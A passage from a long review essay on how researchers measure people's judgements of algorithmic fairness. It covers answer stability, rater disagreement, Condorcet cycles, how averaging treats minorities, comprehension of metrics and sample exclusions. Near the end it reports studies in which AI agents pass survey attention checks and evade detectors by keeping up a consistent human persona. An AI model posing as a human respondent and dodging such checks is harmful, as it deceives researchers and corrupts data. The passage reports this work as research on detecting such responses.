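| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout |
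| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many facts and shifted weight among them |

Keswani and colleagues created these groups by dividing people at the median of each measure, so about half would count as unstable however steady they were. Their definition of model stability also adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, which gives four terms for someone with five sessions but only two for someone with three. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who attended fewer sessions would tend to look less stable.

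The groups did differ in how predictable their choices were. A model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was five points. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, since no model can predict which way a wavering person will go.

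Keswani and colleagues argue that what a designer should do when a person's answers change depends on why they changed. If the person has reflected on the question or adopted a new value, a system that follows their preferences should use the new answer. If they were tired or distracted, the system should ignore the change.

The first two groups show why this is hard to apply. People who rely on fewer facts in later sessions may be saving effort, which would make their early answers the better guide. Or they may have started without a settled view and formed one by making choices, which would make their later answers better. The choices are the same under both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to know people's reasons.

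Response stability doesn't measure when a person's answers changed, but the timing can be informative. Suppose one person chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times, while another alternates. Both have a stability of 50%, which is lower than the average for someone answering by coin toss. Only the first looks like someone who changed their mind, and counting switches would distinguish the two, because the first switched once and the second nine times.

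*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* used a third round of questions to test whether people had changed their judgements for a reason, assuming that a reasoned change should last. The odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for judgements that had already reversed once as for the others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence against reasoned change. But 14% of judgements reversed the first time and 12% the second, so the odds imply that only about a third of the reversed judgements reversed again. Many of the changes may therefore have lasted at least a week.

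The study's other evidence is stronger. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they made 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. People do not always know why they changed an answer, but these figures make it unlikely that deliberate reconsideration explains most of the changes.

Keswani and colleagues found some evidence that people's answers change gradually. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. In three of four tests, predictions for the group that was unstable on both measures also got worse as more questions passed since training. Constant randomness would not produce either pattern, but growing fatigue could produce both, so even a lasting change may not be a reasoned one.

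Asking people for their reasons does not resolve this either. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions to rate how much each fact had influenced them. The ratings matched the fitted models least well in the groups with stable answers, probably because these people named more facts than they used.

Some changed answers are improvements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.44 between people's labels from before the main task and their own later labels, compared with about 0.32 between different people. The paper notes that perfect agreement with one's earlier labels would have ruled out any gain in competence. A respondent who learns to read a table of false negatives might likewise have a good reason to change an answer.

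### From patients to models

Participants in these kidney studies all chose between patients rather than judging which of two models is fairer, and their choices had no consequences for them. Boerstler and colleagues caution that the amount of instability might differ among doctors or kidney patients, or when people face other moral choices.

No published study seems to have asked the same people to judge the fairness of the same models on separate occasions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2021 review of 39 studies, called for reliable and validated measures. Wang and colleagues left the consistency of people's ratings of defendants to future work. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) still lists studies that follow people over time as future work.

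The nearest evidence about fairness itself comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people say how far they agree with general moral statements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies that gave it to the same people twice. The correlation between the two sets of fairness scores was 0.68 in one study and 0.46 in the other. In both studies, this was the lowest correlation among the questionnaire's five scales. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable value. These correlations may exaggerate how much people's answers changed, because a correlation also falls when people's scores are similar to one another, and few people say they oppose fairness.

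Judgements about models could be less stable than choices between patients. Most people have some idea what it means to wait five years for a kidney, but may never have thought about a false discovery rate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the survey-research term "non-attitudes" for answers that people give without having an opinion, and recommend repeating questions to detect them. Such answers can affect the result even after researchers combine them across people. In one set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

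Judgements about models could also be more stable because someone who only counts the positive predictions in each group will get the same count every time. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that repeating a question cannot reveal that a person consistently misunderstands it.

Repeating questions would still improve the methods that infer a person's definition of fairness. Srivastava and colleagues' response model assumes that, with two groups, even someone firmly committed to a definition identifies the model that violates it more at most 62% of the time. On the controversial kidney pairs, people gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. That is 1.8 in log-odds, more than three times the 0.5 that corresponds to 62%. If judgements about models are similarly stable, the formula treats each answer as much weaker evidence than it is. Researchers could estimate the right value by repeating a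 few tables a week later, switching the models' positions in half of them and letting people answer that neither model is fairer.

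## When raters disagree, is it error or a difference in values?

Asking people the same question more than once can also help explain why they disagree with each other. Suppose a researcher shows many people a model and asks whether it is unfair. In one population, each person says "unfair" with a probability of 0.7 each time they are asked. In another, 70% of people always say "unfair" and 30% never do. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time in both populations (0.7² + 0.3²).

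Kappa and similar coefficients compare the answers of different people, so a researcher cannot use them to distinguish the two populations. Asking each person the same question twice would work, because a person's two answers match 58% of the time in the first population and always in the second. If ten people each answered twice and nobody changed their answer, the researcher could practically rule out the first population, where this would happen only 0.4% of the time.

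*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general version of this:

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ/2

τ measures persistent disagreement. It is the variance in people's average answers when "unfair" counts as +1 and "fair" as −1, which equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts their own answer. In the first population both rates are 0.42, so τ is zero. In the second, people never contradict themselves, so τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0), or 0.84. Most real populations probably fall in between. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, two people would disagree about half the time on the most evenly divided pair of kidney patients, while people contradicted their own answers to such pairs about 20% of the time. Roughly three-fifths of the disagreement was therefore persistent.

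*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and "signal" when it comes from people's beliefs and experiences. Whether a disagreement persists only roughly indicates which kind it is, because a misreading can also persist, and someone torn between two values may change their answer.

### Different values or different beliefs?

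People can share a moral principle and still disagree because they have different beliefs about the facts. For example, two people may think that bail decisions should use only information that predicts behaviour, but disagree about whether school grades predict it.

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, tried to separate the two sources of disagreement. They surveyed 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people from a panel that roughly matched the US population. Respondents rated how fair it was to use ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire to decide who gets bail. The Mechanical Turk workers agreed strongly on only two of the ten:

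| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Education and school behaviour | 21% | 71% |

(The table leaves out neutral answers and four of the ten kinds of information.)

Respondents also rated each kind of information on eight properties, such as how relevant, reliable and private it was, whether defendants could control it, and whether it could cause them to breach bail. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then used these ratings to predict whether each person would call the information fair to use, applying a formula with the same weights for everyone. The predictions were 88% accurate for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% accurate for the panel. The researchers conclude that people judge fairness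 from the properties in much the same way, and disagree mainly about how to rate the properties.

Always guessing the majority's verdict on each kind of information would be right about 72% of the time. The formula is right 88% of the time, so it avoids a little over half of that rule's errors. About half of the formula's errors are on ratings of 3 or 4 out of 7, which make up only 17% of the ratings. Some respondents who gave these ratings may have had no firm view to predict.

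It is also unclear whether all eight properties are matters of fact. Relevance had the most influence, and each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by about 2.5. But calling someone's school record "relevant for making this decision" can mean either that it predicts behaviour or that a judge ought to consider it. Raters who take the second meaning are close to answering the fairness question again.

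Respondents may also have adjusted their ratings of the properties to justify their verdicts. To check, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared the ratings with those of a separate group who were never asked about fairness, and found nearly the same distribution. This makes a general shift unlikely, but individuals could still have adjusted their ratings to match their verdicts without changing the overall distribution. A randomly chosen half of the respondents in the main survey judged fairness before rating the properties. If the formula predicted their verdicts better than those of the other half, that would suggest they were justifying their verdicts.

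If the conclusion is right, better evidence could settle some disputes about fairness, though perhaps not those about discrimination. People disagreed most about whether using the information would harm legally protected groups and whether belonging to such a group could cause the trait in question. But neither belief had a significant effect on their judgments, so resolving these two questions might change few of them.

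Raters comparing models have fewer facts to disagree about, because anyone who correctly reads a table of true labels and predictions can see which predictions were wrong.

### Who disagrees with whom?

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020), a later survey, tested whether people's backgrounds predict their answers. In it, 329 Americans rated eight facts about defendants, including race, gender and juvenile record, on the same seven-point scale. Political views were the clearest predictor. The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-point scale, or nearly a full point from one end to the other.

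However, liberals and conservatives ranked the eight facts in almost the same order of fairness. They disagreed about how fair it was to use the facts at all. Asking which of two facts is fairer to use would have hidden most of this disagreement.

Age, gender, race and education had no significant effect on ratings overall. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. These results are suggestive, but only 48 people had attended a hearing. The two results also come from a set of 72 comparisons, which tested nine characteristics other than political views against eight facts. Four of the 72 passed the usual 5% threshold, and three or four would be expected to pass by chance.

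Srivastava and colleagues also found no significant variation between demographic groups, but their sample was too small to rule out large differences. The six-point gap between liberals and conservatives in the crime scenario compares about 74 liberals with 19 conservatives. The true difference could be anywhere from 28 points in the same direction to 16 points in the opposite direction. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 35 points. Demographic parity matched 82% of white participants and 72% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance but could also be real. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 70% would take about 290 people in each group.

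The two studies' findings could both be right, even with larger samples, because liberals and conservatives might use the same rule to decide which of two models is more discriminatory and still disagree about whether either is acceptable.

How an algorithm treats a person can affect their fairness rating more than their background does. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm had decided whether they qualified for "Master" status, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The researchers had actually assigned passes and fails at random. Among the 579 people analysed, those who "failed" rated the algorithm about 1.0 point less fair on a seven-point scale. Learning that the algorithm made far more mistakes for some groups than for others lowered the rating by only 0.4 points.

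Because the passes and fails were random, they must have caused this difference in ratings. If the researchers had asked again without revealing the deception, the people who failed might well have kept giving lower ratings. The disagreement would then look persistent, although the groups had no reason to differ in their principles. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, likewise concludes that how people judge fairness depends on the context and on their social roles.

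### Strict and lenient raters

Liberals and conservatives who rank the facts in the same order but rate them differently resemble Ann and Ben, who agreed on which model was fairer but used the rating scale differently. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, try to separate a rater's standard from the thing the rater is judging. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to a collection of 50,070 social media comments. In total, 11,143 people had answered ten questions about whether the comments were disrespectful, violent, dehumanizing and so on. The formula is

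ln [P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − tₖ

where higher answers mean more hateful. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the question, α is the rater's "severity", and tₖ is the extra hurdle between answer k − 1 and answer k. The name "severity" is confusing here, because a rater with a higher α needs more convincing and flags *fewer* comments.

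The same formula could describe judgements of models, with θ as a model's unfairness. Suppose Ann and Ben each say whether two models are unfair. Model 1 has a θ of 0.5, Model 2 has a θ of −0.5, and δ and t are zero. Ann calls models unfair readily (α = −1) and Ben does not (α = 1):

| | Chance that Ann says "unfair" | Chance that Ben says "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 82% | 38% |
| Model 2 | 62% | 18% |

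Ann and Ben would agree about Model 1 only 42% of the time, even though they have the same view of how the models compare. For both of them, the log-odds of "unfair" are one unit higher for Model 1. If either person calls exactly one of the models unfair, the odds are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, that it is Model 1. These odds follow the Bradley–Terry formula and don't depend on the person's severity, so paired choices remove differences in severity without any correction. With ratings, the researcher has to estimate each person's severity, which works only if different people rate some of the same models or the researcher assigns models at random.

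Agreement statistics do not separate error from differences in values. Sachdeva and Boudol report Krippendorff's alpha for each question asked about 70 comments, each labelled by more than 200 people. Alpha ranged from 0.54 for whether a comment presents a group as inferior or superior to 0.81 for whether it is respectful. The comments were the same for every question, so agreement evidently depends a great deal on the question. But an alpha of 0.54 does not show how much of the disagreement came from different standards and how much from different views about which comments were worse. Agreement also depends on the subject, so these values are not estimates for judgements about fairness.

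Correcting for severity can't remove disagreement about the order of the models. If half of the raters find Model 1 more unfair and the other half Model 2, the formula would give the two models the same score and treat the raters' consistent answers as chance. Researchers can add terms that let a rater's severity vary with the question or with the group under discussion. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for nine AI models acting as raters, and 30 of the 90 combinations of rater and question departed significantly from the simple formula. A person who answers 20 questions gives far less data for estimating such terms.

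When data fit the formula poorly, researchers in the Rasch tradition keep the formula and treat the poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the idea they are trying to measure. In fairness studies, a poor fit could be the first sign that raters are using different definitions of fairness.

Sometimes a rater's severity reflects a difference in values. A person who gives every algorithm a low rating may be a harsh marker, or may believe that algorithms should not decide who gets bail. Correcting for severity removes the difference in either case, so researchers should report the uncorrected ratings too.

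### Three consistent raters and no winner

Pooled preferences can run in a circle when raters have different values, and three common definitions of fairness are enough to cause this. Suppose a bank has 20 applicants from group X, of whom 12 would repay, and 20 from group Y, of whom ten would. Three lending models each make four mistakes in total, so all are 90% accurate, but they differ in how they treat the two groups:

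| Model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in false negative rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 points | 17 points | 10 points |
| B | 10 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| C | 20 points | 10 points | 0 points |

The first rater believes in demographic parity, the second in false negative rate parity and the third in error parity. Each prefers the model with the smaller gap under their own definition:

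| Comparison | First rater | Second rater | Third rater | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| A or C | A | C | C | C |

The majority finds A fairer than B, B fairer than C, and C fairer than A. Political theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Asking the raters again would not remove the cycle, because each would give the same answers.

If the bank holds a knockout vote, whoever sets the order decides the result. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C go first, A is the final winner, and if A and C go first, B is. If a researcher reports only the final winner, readers can't tell that a majority prefers another model to it. Publishing the result for every pair would reveal the cycle.

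### What averaging does to a minority

Another way to pool judgements is to estimate how much weight each person gives to each consideration and then average the weights, which always produces a consistent ranking. Researchers proposed this method for the Moral Machine, a project in which millions of people judged whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that averaging can give a minority less than its share of influence.

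Suppose that 70% of people care only about gaps in approval rates and 30% care only about gaps in false negative rates. Averaging their views gives the two gaps weights of 0.7 and 0.3. When the groups disagree about which of two models is fairer, the average favors the minority's choice only if the models' gaps in false negative rates differ by more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as much as their gaps in approval rates.

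To count how often that happens, Feffer and colleagues treat each group's weights as an arrow. The arrows in this example are at right angles. If differences between models are equally likely to point in any direction, then

share of disputes the minority wins = (angle from the majority's arrow to the average) / (angle from the majority's arrow to the minority's)

For a minority of 30%, this gives:

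| Angle between the groups | Share of comparisons in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. At 180°, where the groups want exactly opposite things, the minority wins no disputes.

Averaging works even less well if people misreport their views to influence the result. In the right-angle example, the majority could claim to *want* larger gaps in false negative rates, giving a weight of −0.43 to closing them. This would cancel out the minority's weight, because 0.7 × −0.43 + 0.3 × 1 is about zero. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Their proof assumes that people state their weights directly, and they argue informally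 that members of a group would not need to conspire. Paid survey workers with no stake in a model have little reason to misreport, but loan applicants whose answers will train the bank's model might.

Honest averaging still treats the minority better than majority rule would, because the minority would lose every dispute if people in this example voted on each pair of models. Counting disputes also ignores how much each one matters. In the right-angle example, the minority wins only 26% of the disputes, but these tend to be the ones with the largest differences in false negative rates. If disputes are weighted by those differences, the minority wins 39% of the total, more than its 30% share of the population. Feffer and colleagues count disputes because choices reveal which option people prefer but not how strongly.

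They also consider alternatives from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. One is to take the median of each weight instead of the average. This removes the incentive to misreport, but in their two-group example the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

Another is random dictatorship, which picks one respondent at random and adopts that person's weights. The minority then has a 30% chance of deciding, and nobody gains by lying. But if a bank did this once, one person's weights would decide every loan. If it drew a new respondent for each applicant, two identical applicants would have the same chance of approval but could get different decisions.

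Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because erratic answers shrink the fitted weights. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size before averaging prevents this, and Feffer and colleagues' example assumes that this has been done.

### Voting, reporting, separating or talking

A majority vote works well when disagreement is random error. In both populations described at the start, the majority of a five-rater panel says "unfair" 84% of the time, and the majority of a large enough panel nearly always does. This loses nothing in the first population, because everyone leans towards "unfair". In the second, it hides the 30% who firmly disagree, and the result looks more certain as the panel grows.

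Reporting the full distribution of answers shows the minority view. But a 70–30 split looks the same in both populations, so a study should also report how often people repeat their own answers. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method called disagreement deconvolution, which scores a model's predictions against each person's stable opinion. A model that always predicted "unfair" could score 100% in the first population, where that is everyone's usual answer, but only 70% in the second, where no other single prediction would do better. The main drawback of reporting a distribution is that it leaves the decision open. A bank still has to choose one lending model and then explain whose view it followed.

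Researchers can also fit a separate model of fairness judgements to each group of raters. This keeps each group's view coherent and would show, for instance, that supporters of demographic parity prefer model A while supporters of error parity prefer model C. But the groups are hard to find. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses raters' backgrounds to filter out careless answers while keeping systematic differences between groups. In tests on artificial data, this method recovered the correct answers better than traditional ways of combining raters' answers. However, it needs background information that predicts how raters disagree, and age, gender and race seem to be poor predictors of disagreement about fairness. Grouping people by their answers avoids this problem but can mistake noise for real groups, as may have happened with Yokota and Nakao's hiring clusters. Small groups also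 leave little data for each model, and the bank still has to choose between the groups' preferred models.

Of these remedies, only deliberation can change raters' views. It seems most promising when people disagree about facts, such as whether school grades predict missed court dates, because they can share evidence. It may also reveal that two people read a table differently. Wang, Harper and Zhu describe a survey by Pierson, who questioned undergraduates before and after an hour-long lecture and discussion about fairness in algorithms. Afterwards, more of them supported using algorithms instead of judges in criminal justice. A lecture can persuade as well as inform, so the change does not show that their later answers were better.

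Discussion also makes the answers less independent. If 12 people agree after talking for an hour, a confident speaker may have swayed the rest, so their votes no longer count as 12 separate pieces of evidence. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording everyone's answers privately before and after the discussion, and by having several groups discuss the same models. Groups that start out divided and reach the same answer may have corrected a shared mistake, but if each group settles on a different answer, the result probably depends on who was in the group.

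## Do participants understand the task, and whom do they represent?

A group discussion can correct a misreading of a fairness definition only if someone in the group has read it correctly. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested how well Americans without special training understand such definitions. They presented each definition as a rule for a hiring manager, such as demographic parity between women and men. Nine questions tested whether people could apply the rule. One was whether it always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. (It does not, because the most qualified applicants may be mostly of one sex.)

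In the first survey, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity and got 6.2 right on average. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers. If the other two had four options each, someone who guessed on every question would get four right on average, so the average score was a little under halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

The second survey randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules: demographic parity, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, or equalized odds, which requires both error rates to be equal. The average score was 53%, not far above the roughly 44% expected from guessing on the full test. Compared with people who had not finished high school, those with at least a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher, and those with only a high school diploma scored no higher.

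Comprehension scores were 11 points lower for equal false negative rates than for demographic parity. Part of this gap may come from the test itself. Saha and colleagues dropped questions that correlated poorly with the rest, which left seven for demographic parity and four for false negatives. The wording probably mattered too. The false negative rule concerns qualified applicants who get no offer, and several participants could not see why anyone would reject a qualified applicant. The survey did not test the positive version of the rule, an equal chance of an offer for qualified applicants.

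These results matter most for studies that explain definitions and ask people to pick one. Srivastava and colleagues' participants only had to read a table, although people can misread tables too.

### Approval without understanding

People who better understood demographic parity liked it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 on the test, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The relationship was much weaker in the second survey, which covered all four rules. The correlation between score and approval was −0.11, so comprehension accounted for only about 1% of the variation in approval.

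Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule also see what it sacrifices. They worry that those who understand a bad rule least will be the least likely to protest it. But careless respondents who tend to agree with whatever statement they read and do badly on the test could produce the same pattern. Asking half of the respondents whether they *dislike* the rule would help separate the two explanations.

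Some people approve or disapprove of something other than the rule. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people said they had partly or wholly used their own ideas about the right decision to answer the test. They averaged under five, compared with 7.1 for people who said they had applied only the rule.

Researchers cannot find these people by asking whether they understand. In both surveys, the median respondent agreed that they were confident about applying the rule. More confident respondents tended to score higher in the first survey (a correlation of 0.39), but confidence was unrelated to scores in the second.

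In *It's the most fair thing to do*, Sarkar and Liem (2024) interviewed 17 people in the Netherlands who work on recruitment, human resources or diversity. They explained five definitions of fairness as ways to choose candidates for the next stage of hiring, and asked for separate ratings of understanding and fairness. The understanding ratings were again self-reported, but participants also thought aloud, which gave the interviewers some chance to notice mistakes.

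All 17 participants understood demographic parity, and most argued that it was unfair. Some objected to considering gender at all. Others said the rule does too little for women, because if 70 men and 30 women apply and 30% of each group advances, the next round has 21 men and nine women. A low fairness rating could therefore come from someone who wants less attention to gender or from someone who wants more.

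Equal opportunity requires a true label, which in this study was the verdict of an earlier selection committee. Participants understood the rule well, but most rated its fairness at 1 or 2 out of 5, often because they didn't trust the committee. Calibration confused most participants. It requires that candidates with the same score be equally likely to be suitable, whatever their gender.

Participants responded more favorably to individual fairness and to counterfactual fairness, under which a candidate's gender must make no difference. But many doubted that these could work in practice or make a workforce more diverse. When participants rated all five definitions again at the end, many ratings had changed, especially for demographic parity. Even professionals who say they understand a definition may not have a settled view of it.

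### One person, several definitions

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let people choose a different definition of fairness for each fact about a loan applicant, whereas most studies look for the one definition a person prefers. They recruited 30 people in Glasgow who had no training or professional experience in developing AI, and spent nearly two hours with each. Participants explored a model that predicts good or bad credit from 20 facts. They chose the facts on which the model should not discriminate, matched each with one of eight definitions or their own, and said how much unfairness they would tolerate.

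The analysis covers 26 people, who chose about six facts each. They most often chose gender, age and being a foreign worker, but 25 of the 26 also chose facts that discrimination law does not usually protect. Fifteen included whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which one participant called "nonsense" as a basis for a credit decision.

| Fact | People who chose it | A leading choice of definition | Typical reason | Average tolerance |
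|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign worker | 21 | Equalized odds | Errors should be equal for good and bad credit risks | 3.2% |
| Age | 20 | Counterfactual fairness | Changing someone's age should not change the result | 6.0% |
| Telephone | 15 | Counterfactual fairness | It has nothing to do with repayment | 4.75% |
| Dependents | 12 | Conditional statistical parity | Compare people whose other circumstances match | 3.5% |

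For gender, participants most often chose a definition of their own, usually a combination of existing ones. Twenty of the 26 used more than one definition, and one person used four, each for a different fact. A method that assigns each person a single definition would misdescribe most of this group.

Nobody chose demographic parity for any of the 128 pairings of a fact with a definition. This supports the suspicion that many people whose choices match demographic parity would not endorse it once they knew what it permits. But the evidence is limited because the sample was small, the setting was credit instead of crime or cancer, and the software described the limitations of each definition, which may have put people off. All but one of the 30 participants had a degree, so they may have understood the definitions better than most borrowers would. Even so, nine said that learning the definitions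 took considerable time and effort.

Participants may have set strict tolerances because they had not considered how much approval rates vary by chance. Suppose a model approves 70% of each of two large groups. In a test on 100 people from each, chance alone would make the approval rates differ by four points or more about 59% of the time. A participant who tolerates a gap of 3.5 points would usually reject this model, even though its underlying approval rates are equal. Luo and colleagues contrast the participants' tolerances with the ten-point gap that developers commonly allow, but participants might have allowed more if someone had explained this variation to them.

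### Who is left after the exclusions?

Luo and colleagues left out four of their 30 participants because these four judged fairness by whether the model used the right information to decide if someone could afford a loan, not by how its results differed between groups. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how people assess results, but it means the study cannot show what share of people think about fairness in terms of results.

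Researchers usually exclude participants for poor-quality answers. Of the 1,100 responses to Yokota and Nakao's survey about hiring models, 189 failed attention checks, 38 were contradictory, 22 looked like they came from bots and 14 were unfinished. Removing these 263 responses (24%) left 837. Suppose 60% of those 837 participants preferred one model. If none of the excluded humans had preferred it, its share among all human respondents would be 47%. If all of them had, it would be 69%. These are extreme cases, but they show that exclusions can make a minority preference look like a majority one.

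The remaining participants differed from the general US population. All had jobs, two-thirds were men and 89% were White. Only about 26 were African American, although every question concerned the treatment of Black and White applicants. Most surprisingly, nearly all reported having developed a machine-learning model. If this is true, the finding that most participants cared more about performance than fairness comes from people whose work may have taught them to judge models by performance. If many of these reports were false, many unreliable answers passed the attention checks.

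An unusual sample distorts a result only if the unusual trait is related to the answers. Of Srivastava and colleagues' workers, 74% were liberal and 19% conservative, compared with 33% and 29% of the US population. But demographic parity fitted both groups' choices about equally well in the crime scenario (80% and 74%). Weighting the groups by their shares of the US population gives 77%, so the political imbalance hardly matters here.

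However, the remaining 38% of the population, who are neither liberal nor conservative, make up only about 7% of the workers. Weighting can't recover the views of people who are barely in the sample. If demographic parity matched the views of only half of this group, the national figure would be about 67%, still a clear majority. A larger danger is that weighting can't correct for a trait nobody measured, such as the habit of doing small tasks quickly for pay.

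If researchers keep participants who fail a comprehension test, some answers will concern a rule the respondent misunderstood. Excluding them disproportionately removes people with little education, who may be among those the model affects most. Sasaki and colleagues' test excluded most of the people in their four-country survey. Wang, Harper and Zhu instead sent people back to the description until they got every quiz question right, and later dropped only 11 of 590 for failing an attention check. This avoids excluding people for failing the quiz, though some could pass by guessing repeatedly. Reporting the results with and without the people who failed would show how much excluding them changes the findings.

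### The public, the people affected or the experts?

Researchers disagree about whom to ask. Srivastava and colleagues think a theory of fairness can do good only if it reflects people's sense of justice, so they favour asking ordinary people.

Luo and colleagues want people subject to a decision to have an equal say with AI experts in whom to protect, how to protect them and how much unfairness to allow. They think leaving this to experts produces too narrow an idea of fairness, and that researchers can add further bias when they translate people's preferences into definitions. In practice, it is hard to distinguish the people affected from the general public. Their participants stood in for borrowers, but 16 of the 30 had never applied for a loan.

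Sarkar and Liem argue for including professionals because professionals know what will happen when an organisation applies a rule. For instance, employers told them they could not track how rejected candidates fared later, so nobody could calculate a false negative rate. A member of the public would probably not know this. But knowing whether a rule is workable does not give someone the authority to decide whether it is fair, and hiring professionals also have their employers' interests to consider.

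The people affected by an algorithm also have interests, which can influence how fair they think it is. In Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment, failing to get the qualification lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness by about one point, while learning that it was biased lowered them by 0.4 points, each with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The bias was large, as the algorithm misjudged 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men.

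Self-interest may not be the whole explanation. Someone who does good work and fails has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes, and one of the six questions behind the fairness rating was whether the algorithm would make mistakes. But failing also lowered the ratings of people who had expected to fail, and for them the result was not evidence of a mistake.

The effect is large enough to mislead a company that scores its models by customer feedback. If it carried over to lending, a model that approves 80% of applicants would be rated about 0.4 points fairer than one that approves 40%, because more of the raters got a loan. Bias lowered the biased algorithm's rating by the same amount. The lender could avoid this problem by comparing the models' ratings separately among approved and refused applicants, or by asking people before they know their result. Luo and colleagues took the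 second approach and never told participants how the model would classify them.

Self-interest also seems to affect some people more than others. Failing changed women's ratings more than men's. It also changed the ratings of people without a bachelor's degree more than those of people with a higher degree, which barely changed. Only 70 participants had a higher degree, so the comparison by education is uncertain. If it holds, a panel of highly educated people would be less swayed by their own results, but also less representative of the people affected.

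Asking several groups is a compromise, but researchers must still decide how much weight to give each group, since averaging can sideline minorities. Yokota and Nakao recommend recruiting diverse evaluators and checking whether those with unusual preferences share some background.

### Is the respondent a person?

Online surveys now also collect answers from language models. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They estimate that under 10% of participants on Prolific, a research recruitment site, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk used AI help for at least one written answer. The true rates are unknown because the researchers had to infer AI use from behaviour and could not distinguish people who used AI to polish a sentence from those who had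 it write the whole answer.

Many of the best-known fairness experiments used participants from Mechanical Turk. Those from 2018 to 2020 predate ChatGPT, so participants could not have used it to answer. Repeating the experiments on the same platform today might not measure human opinion, because participants could use chatbots. Srivastava and colleagues guarded against careless answers partly by making people explain each choice in writing, which is now the easiest part of the task to give to a chatbot.

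Standard attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", no longer distinguish people from AI agents. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built on three small open models filled in a web survey 600 times and passed every attention check embedded in its question pages.

Some other checks still work, at least against respondents who don't try to avoid detection. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use, and that AI-assisted answers to simple open-ended attention checks followed distinctive patterns. They also recommend asking respondents directly about AI. The commercial browser agents they tested often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin detected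 no AI use among people who had been asked to avoid it, but blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that text detectors easily spot simple AI use in surveys but do little better than chance when an agent plays a consistent character throughout. Such agents still left traces in how they behaved as respondents, and combining several of these traces improved detection by 0.14 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, targeted instructions can remove any one of these traces.

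Undetected AI answers could make a fairness survey look more reliable than it is. Suppose people are evenly split between two models, but 30% of the responses come from a chatbot that always picks the first. The survey will report a 65% majority for that model, and agreement between respondents will rise from 50% to about 55%. If the researchers repeat the question to check for stability, the chatbot will pick the same model every time.

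## Can human fairness judgements serve as a benchmark?

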